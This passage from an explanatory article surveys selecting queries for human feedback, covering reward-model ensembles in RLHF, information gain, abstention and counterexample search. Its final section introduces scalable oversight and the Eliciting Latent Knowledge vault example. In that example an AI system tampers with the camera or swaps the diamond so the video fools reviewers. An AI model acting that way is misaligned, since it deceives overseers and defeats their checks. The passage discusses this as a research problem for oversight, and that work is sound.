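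A probability can be a better label for such an input. About 90 answers are enough to estimate a 60% share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Gruber and colleagues also consider labels that are distributions over possible probabilities, which can express uncertainty about the share. They recommend training and testing models with measures that compare distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A learner that eliminates hypotheses based on single labels can't do this, because one reader's answer can't rule out a hypothesis that predicts 60% of readers will be offended.

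Gruber and colleagues also argue that selecting inputs by entropy is unsuitable when people reasonably differ. If a model has correctly learned to expect a 60–40 split in people's answers to an input, its entropy on that input will be high, so the system will keep selecting it. Expected information gain avoids this problem once the committee members agree on the split.

Separating variation from error is difficult, partly because the reasoning tends to be circular. Researchers take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Asking the same people twice can expose random slips, as it did for Abercrombie and colleagues, but it can't distinguish a stable opinion from a mistake that someone makes both times. Gruber and colleagues describe a more direct approach, in which annotators explain their labels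 and then judge whether the explanations are valid. This might catch a reviewer who gives "there is a drain" as a reason, if someone judging the explanations knows why it is a bad one.

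## What happened when reward models chose the comparisons?

Some tasks, such as making a robot walk or summarizing an article, don't have labels like "cow" and "camel". People find it hard to score attempts at these tasks consistently, but they can often say which of two attempts is better. A reward model is a neural network that learns from such comparisons to score behavior. Researchers can then train a robot controller or a chatbot to get high scores. Learning a good reward model can take tens of thousands of comparisons, so researchers have tried using model disagreement to choose the pairs.

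Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. Their reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip and adds these up, which gives totals R₁ and R₂ for the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

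This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the formula behind chess players' Elo ratings. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns a higher probability to the choices people made.

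### Near-ties and sharp conflicts

To choose queries, researchers train a committee of reward models, usually called an ensemble, on the same comparisons. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes the usual score, p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of members that rate the first clip higher. This score is the variance of the members' votes. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly, and it ranks pairs in the same order as the entropy H(p).

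The votes leave out how confident each member is. Suppose a committee has four members. For one pair of clips, two members give the first clip a 51% chance of being preferred and two give it 49%. For another pair, two give it 95% and two give it 5%. Both pairs split the votes evenly:

| Pair | Members' predictions | p(1 − p) | Variance of the predictions | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
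| Near-tie | 51%, 51%, 49%, 49% | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 bits |
| Sharp conflict | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.71 bits |

On the near-tie, all four members predict that the person is about equally likely to choose either option. If they are right, the answer will be close to random. Because their predictions are so similar, either answer would also provide little evidence for one member over another.

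The last column shows the BALD score, applied to the two possible answers. Mehta and Losey (2022) used this score in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, where a robot arm shows a person two movements and asks which is better. They explain that it favors pairs on which every member is confident but some contradict others. The variance of the predicted probabilities, which some later methods use, also separates the two pairs.

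Counting votes is especially crude in a small committee. Christiano and colleagues used three reward models and drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. If they scored pairs by counting votes, as Shin and colleagues describe the method, the only possible scores were 0 for a unanimous committee and 2/9 for a two-to-one split. Whenever more than a tenth of the candidates split the committee, there were too many split pairs to select them all, and because their scores were identical, near-ties were as likely to be selected as sharp conflicts.

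### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues tested their selection method by replacing it with random choice. A program answered all the queries, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers averaged five runs with 700 answers for each robot task and three runs with 5,500 answers for each Atari game. They concluded that selecting by disagreement hurt performance on some tasks, and called their method a crude approximation. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe the same results more favorably, saying the method improved performance on about three-quarters of the tasks.

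In other experiments, human contractors compared clips lasting one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds per pair. On most of the robot tasks, their answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's. In many of the games, training on human answers worked about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from the program. All these runs selected pairs by disagreement, and none had people judge random pairs for comparison. Some of the shortfall could therefore be because the selected pairs were hard to judge, but Christiano and colleagues suggest other causes, including labeling errors and inconsistency between contractors. In the game Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

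The contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a preference for each clip, while the researchers left "can't tell" pairs out of the training data. Leaving them out avoids training on guesses, but the committee still disagrees as much as before and may select similar pairs again. In one task, the pendulum was often off the side of the screen, so the researchers warned contractors to expect many "can't tells". They told contractors working on the games to use this answer as little as possible unless they were truly confused, which may have led some to guess instead.

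To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. This limits how strongly a single mistake affects training. Suppose the reward model scores one clip 10 points higher than the other, and the person picks the lower-scoring clip. The training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the person's choice, would be about 10 without the assumption but is about 3 with it. The 10% applies equally to all pairs, however, so it doesn't account for the possibility that people make more mistakes on the selected ones.

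A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues went back to choosing pairs at random in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They had found that using the committee's uncertainty estimates to choose pairs worked no better than random choice and slowed down updates to the reward model. A program answered the comparisons in most of their experiments on nine games, and contractors answered them in some.

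Later results for robots and simulated control tasks were mixed but somewhat better. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that selecting by disagreement improved performance in some robot tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. Shin and colleagues, who took their pairs from existing recordings of behavior, report that ensemble disagreement worked better than the other approaches they compared. In one demonstration, a person's choices between recorded movements taught a simulated robot to circle a maze counterclockwise, although no recording showed a full circuit.

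Shin and colleagues also found that, on many of the standard tests for learning from recordings, replacing all the true rewards with zero or another constant often led to behavior that was as good or better. Success on such a test is weak evidence of a good reward model, so it can't show whether better comparisons were useful. They therefore chose tasks on which a meaningless reward made behavior much worse, and added some of their own.

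The length of the clips may matter more than which ones a system selects. In simulated control tasks, *LEMUR* (2026) compared random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Choosing uncertain pairs helped modestly, but how much behavior each query covered mattered significantly more. Christiano and colleagues also found longer clips more useful per comparison, and in the Atari games people often found longer clips easier to judge because they gave more context.

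### Summaries judged by people

Comparing texts takes much longer than comparing clips. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. They also describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons and produced a model that copied the first sentences of each article. The researchers on that project thought that labelers under time pressure had preferred copied text because it was a quick sign of accuracy. More comparisons by the same labelers wouldn't have corrected this systematic error.

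Gleave and Irving used a different dataset, in which people had compared summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, their program drew 16 unlabeled pairs at random, picked one, and looked up the stored human answer, until it had 4,096 answers. They repeated this five times for each of four methods. One method picked the pair on which the committee's predictions varied most, and another picked the pair for which a model's prediction was least certain. A third chose a committee member at random and picked the pair with the highest reward predicted by that member. None of these three did significantly better than random choice.

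A second experiment suggests that the problem was largely the committee. Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human comparisons and used it to supply the labels, so they knew the correct probability for each pair. They then checked whether the committee disagreed most where its predictions were furthest from those probabilities. The correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 for a committee of three and at most 0.36 for one of 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared).

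All the members of the ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, with only the final layer set at random, and Gleave and Irving suspect this left them too similar. Lee and colleagues saw something comparable when networks with different random starts all learned the same background feature. The failure to beat random choice is therefore weak evidence about human answers. The selection was also mild, because the program picked the best of only 16 pairs at a time.

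### Language models in 2026

Studies from 2026 tested selection on larger language models, and their results conflict. In all four of the studies below, software answered the queries.

The most positive result comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter language model. For each prompt, the model generated 16 responses, giving 120 possible pairs. A committee of 100 small networks, all attached to one large network, predicted which response in each pair a person would prefer. The researchers then asked about the pair on which those predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 answers, their method matched a standard method that used 200,000.

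That tenfold saving reflects both selection and continual updating. The standard method collected all its comparisons on responses from the original model, while the new one kept updating the model and asking about its latest responses. Christiano and colleagues had already found that collecting comparisons only at the start worked badly. In the game Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. For a fairer comparison, Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that kept updating but asked about two of the 16 responses chosen at random. They report enormous gains from both continual updating and selection. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million answers by extending the curves well beyond their data.

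*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses disagreement within a committee to decide which prompts to send to an outside judge. Each committee member votes for its favorite among 20 responses to a prompt. The committee supplies the preference unless the votes are widely spread, in which case the outside judge does. In the experiments, this judge was another reward model.

To test this, they sent the same proportion of prompts to the judge at random. On a model with about one billion parameters, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every number of answers compared. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. Choosing by disagreement also did better overall in all three paired runs, though that would happen one time in eight if the two methods were equally good. Random assignment also leaves the committee to answer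 some prompts its members disagree on, so part of the gain may come from avoiding bad automatic answers.

AERO also did well against complete training methods on AlpacaEval 2, a test scored by a separate automated judge. With AERO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 15.3% after 31,500 outside answers, compared with 12.9% after 64,000 for a method that asked about randomly sampled responses. For the one-billion-parameter model, the top three methods scored too closely to tell which was best.

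In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that the most uncertain pairs could be worse than random ones. They collected responses from 30 language models to about 60,000 prompts, selected one pair per prompt, and had another language model score both responses for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. They then used each set of pairs to train a reward model and, separately, for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

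| How the method picks pairs | Gain of the language model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large predicted quality gap (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large predicted quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The gains are on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model's gains are averaged over four tests, and the reward model's come from one. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for language models or 0.02 for reward models. By that standard, the most uncertain pairs were clearly worse than random ones for training the language model and about as good for training the reward model.

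InfoMax computes the highest and lowest plausible probability that one response is better, and picks the pair with the widest range. This favors pairs whose responses look about equally good. Suppose the difference in reward between two responses is uncertain by 2 in either direction. If the best estimate of the difference is zero, the probability ranges from 12% to 88%, or 76 points. If the estimate is 3, it ranges from 73% to 99%, or 26 points. Melikidze and colleagues argue that language models learn more from pairs with a clear difference in quality, which are also likely to be easier to judge.

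A comparison can evidently improve a reward model without giving a language model a good example to learn from, which may help reconcile the results. In the Google DeepMind method, the language model also trained on the responses that the reward model ranked highest and lowest for each prompt, so it didn't rely only on pairs that divided the committee.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) reports little or no benefit from selection across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The method picks the prompts whose responses are hardest for the language model to predict, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. It doesn't measure disagreement within a committee. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and models from the GPT-5 family. Selection didn't consistently improve win rates, and each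 round took about 20 times as long.

Using reward models to choose the pairs did sometimes prevent a collapse in general ability. When Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, its average accuracy on standard tests fell by 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and stayed level with selected ones. The standard deviation across the random runs was 16 points, because a few of them collapsed. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have already learned so much that almost any varied set of comparisons is enough. They tested only one selection method and no model above seven billion parameters.

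### Are the selected pairs noisier?

Whether people can answer the selected questions depends on the score used to select them. Gleave and Irving think that choosing the pairs a single model was least sure about failed because people's preferences on such pairs are often close to random. In their data, this randomness varied greatly between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the uncertainty that more training could remove. Scores that require the models in a committee to disagree confidently should avoid many of these pairs, if the committee can distinguish close calls from clear ones.

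Two examples from Asghari and colleagues suggest that selecting for disagreement can even make comparisons easier. One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from food was positive or negative. The reward models disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give a person almost nothing to choose between. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral.", which clearly differ, although people could reasonably disagree about which is right.

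In the other example, the prompt asked for the main reason an article gave for an executive order. Both responses in the most divisive pair gave the same reason but explained it differently. A person would have to compare the explanations, which takes more work than checking whether the answer is correct.

AERO filters out close calls by discarding pairs for which the members' own predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a 71–29 split, or more so. Removing the filter made results only slightly worse, mainly in the second half of training. However, the judge always preferred the response with the higher reward, so even the closest calls got consistent answers. The filter could matter more with people, who might answer close calls almost at random.

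Selected prompts may also differ in ways unrelated to how clear the comparison is. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that prompts with high disagreement, or the responses to them, may be longer, and that the responses may be more likely to hit a length limit. Its proposed experiment includes a control group with similar initial scores, chosen without regard to disagreement. This would help separate the effect of disagreement from that of training on hard examples.

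### From simulated answers to human ones

Simulated answers can include some human error. The Google DeepMind simulator was a reward model trained on real human preferences, and it drew each answer at random from its predicted probabilities. If it gave one response a 60% chance of being preferred, it chose the other response 40% of the time. The gains therefore persisted despite a realistic amount of random error on close calls, to the extent that the simulator's probabilities match people's.

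The test doesn't cover human errors that the simulator fails to reproduce, such as choosing wrongly when tired or missing a mistake in a long response. The same simulator measured the final win rates, so a model that learned the simulator's biases would appear to have improved. Oh and colleagues show that win rates measured this way can be misleading. Some of their models won more than 90% of comparisons according to the weakest judge, while the models' accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 percentage points.

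Singhal and colleagues say that their judge doesn't capture the randomness of human feedback, and they leave tests with people for future work. *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that selection methods will perform similarly on very noisy data, which would remove much of their advantage.

By a rough calculation, a small drop in people's accuracy could cancel the saving from selecting pairs. Suppose a system needs half as many answers with selected pairs as with random ones when people are equally accurate on both. An answer to a two-way question supplies 0.19 bits at 75% accuracy and half as much at 68%, so a drop of 7 percentage points on the selected pairs would cancel the whole saving. A 5-point drop would cancel more than half of it. When Totakura and colleagues selected texts by a single model's uncertainty, workers' accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points. Those workers were sorting texts into categories,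 so the drop for comparisons could be smaller or larger.

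## Can selection be changed so that people can answer?

Researchers have tried to account for people's limits when selecting queries, so that wrong answers don't cancel out the savings. They have changed how a system scores queries, where it gets its inputs, which answers it accepts and whom it asks. Most of the support for these changes comes from proofs and simulations, and only a few studies have tested them on people.

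### Predicting how the person will choose

A score can account for the person if it includes a model of how people choose. In an example from *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a household robot must learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. At first, every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely. A robot that tries to halve the possibilities might ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. The right answer would rule out half the speeds, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

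This robot uses volume removal, a popular method that tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible with each query. For a choice between two movements, the score is

2m(1 − m),

where m is the probability that the person picks the first movement, averaged over the candidates. The score is highest when m is one half. If the two movements are identical, every candidate predicts a 50% chance, so m is exactly one half. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical movements therefore gets the highest possible score, although the answer would reveal nothing. They think volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck on some other pair.

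Their alternative is expected information gain, with the Bradley–Terry formula as the model of the person's choices. It is the BALD score with candidate reward functions as the committee. They interpret its first term as the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the term it subtracts as the person's own uncertainty when choosing. Suppose half the candidates rate the first movement higher by an amount d, and the other half rate the second higher by the same amount. The robot's uncertainty is one bit whatever d is. Each candidate predicts that the person will pick its favorite with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so the gain is

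1 − H(1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)).

The gain is 0.72 bits when the difference d is 3, but only 0.002 bits when d is 0.1 and the person picks the better movement 52.5% of the time. For small differences the gain is roughly 0.18d², so halving the difference cuts the gain to about a quarter. Identical movements have zero gain, so they become the worst possible query rather than the best.

In simulations of four tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than on random pairs.

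Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. In each task, people answered 15 queries from each method in a mixed order, without knowing which method produced each one. They rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal also produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and its difference from information gain was significant in driving and tossing. In those two tasks, people preferred the behavior the robot had learned from the information-gain queries.

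The user study shows that volume removal selects hard questions. It had no random pairs for comparison, so it doesn't show that information gain selects easier questions than chance would. Information gain also depends on the choice model, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a choice is hard only when the options are about equally good. A person comparing two long summaries might miss a serious error in one, but the formula would still predict an easy choice if the reward models gave the summaries very different scores.

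A designer can account for other kinds of difficulty by subtracting a penalty from the information gain. One penalty that Bıyık and colleagues tried favors pairs that differ mainly in a single feature, because these may be easier to interpret. They prove that the robot should stop asking once every query's penalty exceeds its information gain. EPIG, which counts only information about useful predictions, would still need a separate penalty for difficulty.

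### Keeping invented situations realistic

A program that builds its own queries can produce meaningless ones, as the search for controversial digits did. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, try to prevent this with a generative model, which learns from recorded behavior what usually happens in an environment. Their method, ReQueST, searches for an imagined sequence of events τ that maximizes

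J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is an acquisition score, p(τ) is the probability that the generative model gives the sequence, and λ is the weight on realism. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the program retrains a committee of reward models and searches again.

The method uses four versions of J in turn. One measures disagreement as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and the committee's average, which equals the BALD score. The other three select, respectively, for high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and behavior unlike anything already labeled.

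Suppose a bizarre sequence scores 0.9 for disagreement and has a log probability of −40, while a more ordinary one scores 0.6 and has a log probability of −10. The search picks the bizarre sequence if λ is below 0.01 and the ordinary one if λ is above it. Reddy and colleagues warn that with λ at zero, the user may not understand the queries, and the situations they show may never come up in use. If λ is very high, the search can't reach the unusual cases that would distinguish the reward models.

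But people can't always answer a realistic question. Reddy and colleagues illustrate their method with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train hit several people or divert it toward one. If the training examples include only cases where staying on course harms fewer people, they can't show whether the user cares only about the number harmed or also objects to causing harm directly. An answer to the trolley problem would distinguish these two views. Anyone can picture the problem, but many people would find it hard to answer.

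In a navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one, while agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. These results show that the queries ReQueST builds can be informative. They don't show that the realism term makes queries easier for people to answer, because the tests used simulated users, which can label incomprehensible sequences as easily as clear ones.

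*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later tested ReQueST with human contractors. The agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge of the world or, in another version, touching certain blocks. Contractors watched generated videos and drew a curve showing how good each moment was. In the version with the edge, the agent collected two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than a standard method.

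Most of the human work went into making the imagined video realistic. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world so that the program could learn to imagine it, while drawing the curves took only 10 hours. The contractors had a simple rule to follow, with positive values for approaching an apple and negative values near a hazard. Rahtz and colleagues built their queries to have very high or very low predicted reward, not to make a committee of models disagree. Their trial therefore shows that people can judge imagined behavior when the video is good and the rule is clear, but it doesn't test the kind of query most likely to confuse them.

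### Letting people decline to answer

Letting people abstain can make their answers much more informative. Suppose someone knows the answer to 60% of questions that have two possible answers. If they must guess the rest, they are right 80% of the time, and each question yields 0.28 bits. If they can say "I cannot tell" instead, each question yields 0.6 bits on average, because all the answers they do give are correct. This assumes that people recognize when they don't know, and the reviewers who were misled by drains did not.

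An abstention can also be informative. Bıyık and colleagues added an "about equal" option to the choice between two movements, which consistently reduced wrong answers in simulations. Under their formula and settings, a person picks this option 46% of the time when the movements are equally good but only 10% of the time when one leads by 3, so picking it is evidence that the two are close. The two yes-or-no questions that Wang and colleagues asked their students similarly let a person accept or reject both of the classifiers' labels.

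Some people abstain only until they have decided what a category means. In *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2016) give the example of a person sorting web pages into basketball and everything else. Most pages are easy to label, but one selling basketball jerseys is not. After seeing several such pages, the person may settle on a rule and label all of them without trouble. An earlier study observed this in real people collecting pages about travel, who decided separately how to treat rental cars and medical tourism.

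In the formal model, the labeler at first abstains on every input of an unclear kind. Each new one has a probability β of triggering an "epiphany", after which the labeler answers all inputs of that kind correctly. The learning algorithm draws random inputs from the disagreement region and eliminates no hypotheses when the labeler abstains.

An epiphany takes 1/β queries on average. If β is 5%, the average is 20 queries, and a 95% chance of at least one epiphany requires 59. Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most about (3/β) ln(4/δ) queries beyond those for ordinary learning, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With several unclear kinds of input, the number of extra queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of kinds.

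The learner doesn't always have to wait for an epiphany. Huang and colleagues simulated a search for a threshold at 0.5 with a permitted error of 5%. When the labeler was unclear about numbers between 0.4 and 0.6, the extra queries grew almost in proportion to 1/β, and a labeler who never had an epiphany would leave a fifth of the inputs in dispute. When the unclear range was 0.7 to 0.9, β made no difference, because a few clear answers removed that range from the disagreement region.

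Huang and colleagues found the same contrast in a test on separating handwritten 5s from other digits. Active learning needed as many labels as random selection when the simulated labeler couldn't at first label 3s, which resemble 5s, and epiphanies were rare. When the labeler couldn't at first label 1s instead, active learning always needed far fewer labels than random selection. They suggest that showing people a screenful of similar items might bring on an epiphany faster than asking about them one at a time. Their simulations didn't include real labelers, who might guess before they have a rule or change the rule later.

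A system can also ask users in words what they want instead of asking for labels, as the multiple-choice tool in Barnaby's study did. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) had GPT-4 propose eight yes-or-no questions about which of ten products a shopper wanted, then calculated which question was expected to give the most information and asked that one. Three questions chosen this way identified the product more often than four that GPT-4 chose without the calculation. However, GPT-4 also played the shoppers, and the calculation doesn't account for questions that a shopper can't answer.

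### Asking someone better qualified

A query that one person can't answer may be easy for another. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) considers a physician whose labels are expensive and a medical resident whose labels are cheap but sometimes wrong. An extra classifier predicts which inputs the two would label differently, and the system sends those to the physician and the rest to the resident.

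This can fail if the extra classifier misses differences. The resident's mistakes on those inputs then enter the training data, and collecting more labels in the same way won't remove them. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore put a strict limit on missed differences and, within that limit, send as few inputs as possible to the physician. They train the extra classifier only on the current disagreement region, where the queries come from, and retrain it as the region shrinks. The resident and the physician both have to label the inputs used for this training.

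This method can deal with systematic errors. In the earlier X-ray example, if the resident is reliable except when a drain is visible, the extra classifier can learn to detect drains. With leftover drains in 3% of the pool and untreated collapsed lungs in 5%, the physician then answers three-eighths of the queries from these two groups, and the resident answers the rest. But the method treats the physician's labels as correct, so it doesn't help if the physician makes the same errors.

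Zhang and Chaudhuri's results are theoretical. They prove that the method saves physician labels when the resident is predictably right in much of the disagreement region. If the resident makes mistakes mainly near the boundary, the method saves labels early on but stops saving them as the region shrinks toward the boundary. In the worst case, the number of physician labels grows as fast as it would without a resident.

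Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, choose the inputs and the labelers together. They estimate the chance of a wrong label from the labeler's general accuracy and the model's uncertainty about the input. They prove that if mistakes become more likely as accuracy falls or uncertainty rises, giving the most uncertain inputs to the most accurate labelers minimizes the highest chance of error. Their method, OLAS, selects the most uncertain inputs but skips any whose estimated chance of error exceeds a set limit.

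This approach relies on the model's uncertainty to indicate what people find hard. Uncertainty and human difficulty were only weakly related among Hachey's astronomy students. Ahadi and colleagues found some support for the relationship when crowd workers labeled music clips, as the workers' estimated error rate rose with the model's uncertainty.

With simulated mistakes, OLAS had the best average score in nine of ten comparisons, covering five datasets and two formulas for error. But the simulation made a label wrong whenever its calculated error reached 0.2, and OLAS used the same limit, so its filter rejected the labels that the simulation would make wrong. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules aren't independent. Real mistakes have no such cutoff, so the size of these gains means little.

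A test on the music clips was closer to real use, but most of its labels still came from a model. The 44 workers had labeled only 9.6% of the possible worker-clip pairs, so when a method requested a missing answer, the program generated one from an estimated error rate. OLAS reached an average F-score of 0.682, while a simpler method that also matched the most uncertain clips with the best workers, but had no limit on error, reached 0.690. In a test with simulated labelers on car warranty claims from Ford, OLAS scored 0.103 and the two nearest methods scored 0.101, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

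OLAS needs some inputs with known correct labels to estimate the error rates, and the music test used 140. It also gives each labeler a single accuracy figure, so it can't represent a resident who is good at everything except X-rays with drains. Each input gets only one label, so a second person can't catch a mistake.

### Asking about a similar input

When an answer looks wrong, a system can ask about a similar input instead of repeating the question. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) adds this step to methods that look for typical inputs rather than inputs on which models disagree. These methods treat a labeled picture as representing all pictures within a certain distance of it, then look for the picture that would represent the most new ones. A wrong label can therefore misrepresent all the pictures nearby.

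Shafir and colleagues' method checks for suspicious labels after each small batch of answers. One version trains several simple classifiers on different parts of the labeled data and flags a label if fewer than half of them predict it. The neighborhood of a flagged picture then counts as unrepresented, so the system may select another picture from it. They prefer this to asking about the same picture again because the same person would probably make the same mistake.

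However, a similar picture may be just as hard to label. They therefore give lower priority to neighborhoods with suspicious labels. If an estimated 40% of the labels in a neighborhood are wrong, its pictures count for 60% as much. They tested this version on small photographs for which 40.2% of the human labels were wrong, and it generally did slightly better than the original selection method.

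Combining such a filter with disagreement-based selection would be risky. The filter flags labels that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data, and a correct label for an exception doesn't fit it either. If every labeled animal on sand so far is a camel, the label for the first cow on sand will look like a mistake. Throwing it out would remove the evidence that the classifier should rely on the animal and not the background.

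### Letting the person find the example

People often can't answer a question chosen for them but can easily think of a clear example. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) suggest having the person search for a counterexample, an input that every surviving hypothesis classifies wrongly. For instance, an editor working on a hate-speech filter might look for an obviously hateful message that the filter let through.

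This helps most with rare classes. In Hanneke's example, the positive class is a single interval between 0 and 1. If the interval covers a thousandth of the range, a learner may need about a thousand labels to find it. If a person supplies one number inside it, the learner can find both ends by repeated halving, in about 20 queries.

Their algorithm starts with the simplest family of hypotheses, such as the rule that everything is negative. A counterexample shows that the family is too simple, so the learner moves to the next family that fits all the known labels. It then uses ordinary label queries to shrink the disagreement region before requesting another search. If the positive inputs form k separate intervals and the permitted error is ε, the algorithm needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 13 for three intervals and an error of one in a thousand.

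A search can also expose mistakes that disagreement within a committee would not reveal. If every member classifies by background, they all label a cow on sand as a camel, so disagreement-based selection does not pick that image. A person looking at the predictions can point out the mistake. Beygelzimer and colleagues add that the person's label is likely to be right, because people can pick an example they are sure of.

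But clear counterexamples become scarce as the learner improves. Suppose a person must show that a threshold lies above 0.5 by finding a number above 0.5 whose label is still negative. If the true threshold is 0.9, they can use 0.7. If it is 0.51, they can use only numbers between 0.5 and 0.51, which are as hard to judge as the ones an ordinary learner would have selected.

The guarantee also requires the person to report correctly when no counterexample exists. The algorithm uses that report to decide when to stop, but an editor who has searched for an hour without finding a counterexample can't be sure that none exists. Searching will usually take longer than labeling, which is why Beygelzimer and colleagues use it only to supplement ordinary queries.

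### The ambiguities that easy questions leave

Avoiding hard questions does no harm if an easier one settles the same ambiguity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier for collapsed lungs might have learned any of three rules. There is a 50% chance that it detects drains, a 25% chance that it detects every collapsed lung, and a 25% chance that it detects only large collapses. General doctors will answer the queries. Their mistakes are random, and the learner is given their error rates.

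| X-ray | Information if answered correctly | Chance of a correct answer | Information after allowing for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large collapse, drain | 0 bits | 98% | 0 bits |
| Large collapse, no drain | 1 bit | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Small collapse, drain | 0.81 bits | 60% | 0.02 bits |
| Small collapse, no drain | 0.81 bits | 60% | 0.02 bits |

A filter that rejects queries with less than a 75% chance of a correct answer leaves only the large collapses. The ones without a drain are still enough to rule out the drain rule. But the other two rules agree on every large collapse, so however many of these X-rays the doctors label, the labels can't show whether the classifier misses small collapses.

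A score that allows for mistakes, such as the one in the last column, delays the hard queries without excluding them. Once the drain rule has been ruled out, questions about large collapses provide no more information, while each answer about a small collapse provides 0.03 bits. A reliable vote would take about 65 answers from general doctors but only three from specialists who are right 90% of the time, and the specialists would be needed only for the small collapses. If no specialist is available and 0.03 bits isn't worth a doctor's time, Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule would end the questions and leave the ambiguity unresolved.

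## What if the models disagree exactly where the reviewer is wrong?

A specialist could settle the question about small collapses, but some work is too hard for any specialist to judge. A person approving a long plan from an AI system may be unable to tell whether it will work, however carefully they read it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they couldn't judge unaided. Most of these methods give the reviewer AI help, such as a critique of the work or a debate between two models.

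In the X-ray example, the learner went wrong because one of its hypotheses happened to match a habit of the reviewers. A more general hypothesis would predict whatever the reviewers answer, so it would fit all their answers, including the wrong ones.

### Two ways to report on a vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this possibility with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

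Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. A sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The predictor must have taken the swap or the tampering into account to predict that video correctly, so it contains information that something is wrong, which the video doesn't show.

To get it out, researchers could train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would supply the training labels for simple cases, in which any tampering is obvious. But two very different reporters would fit those labels:

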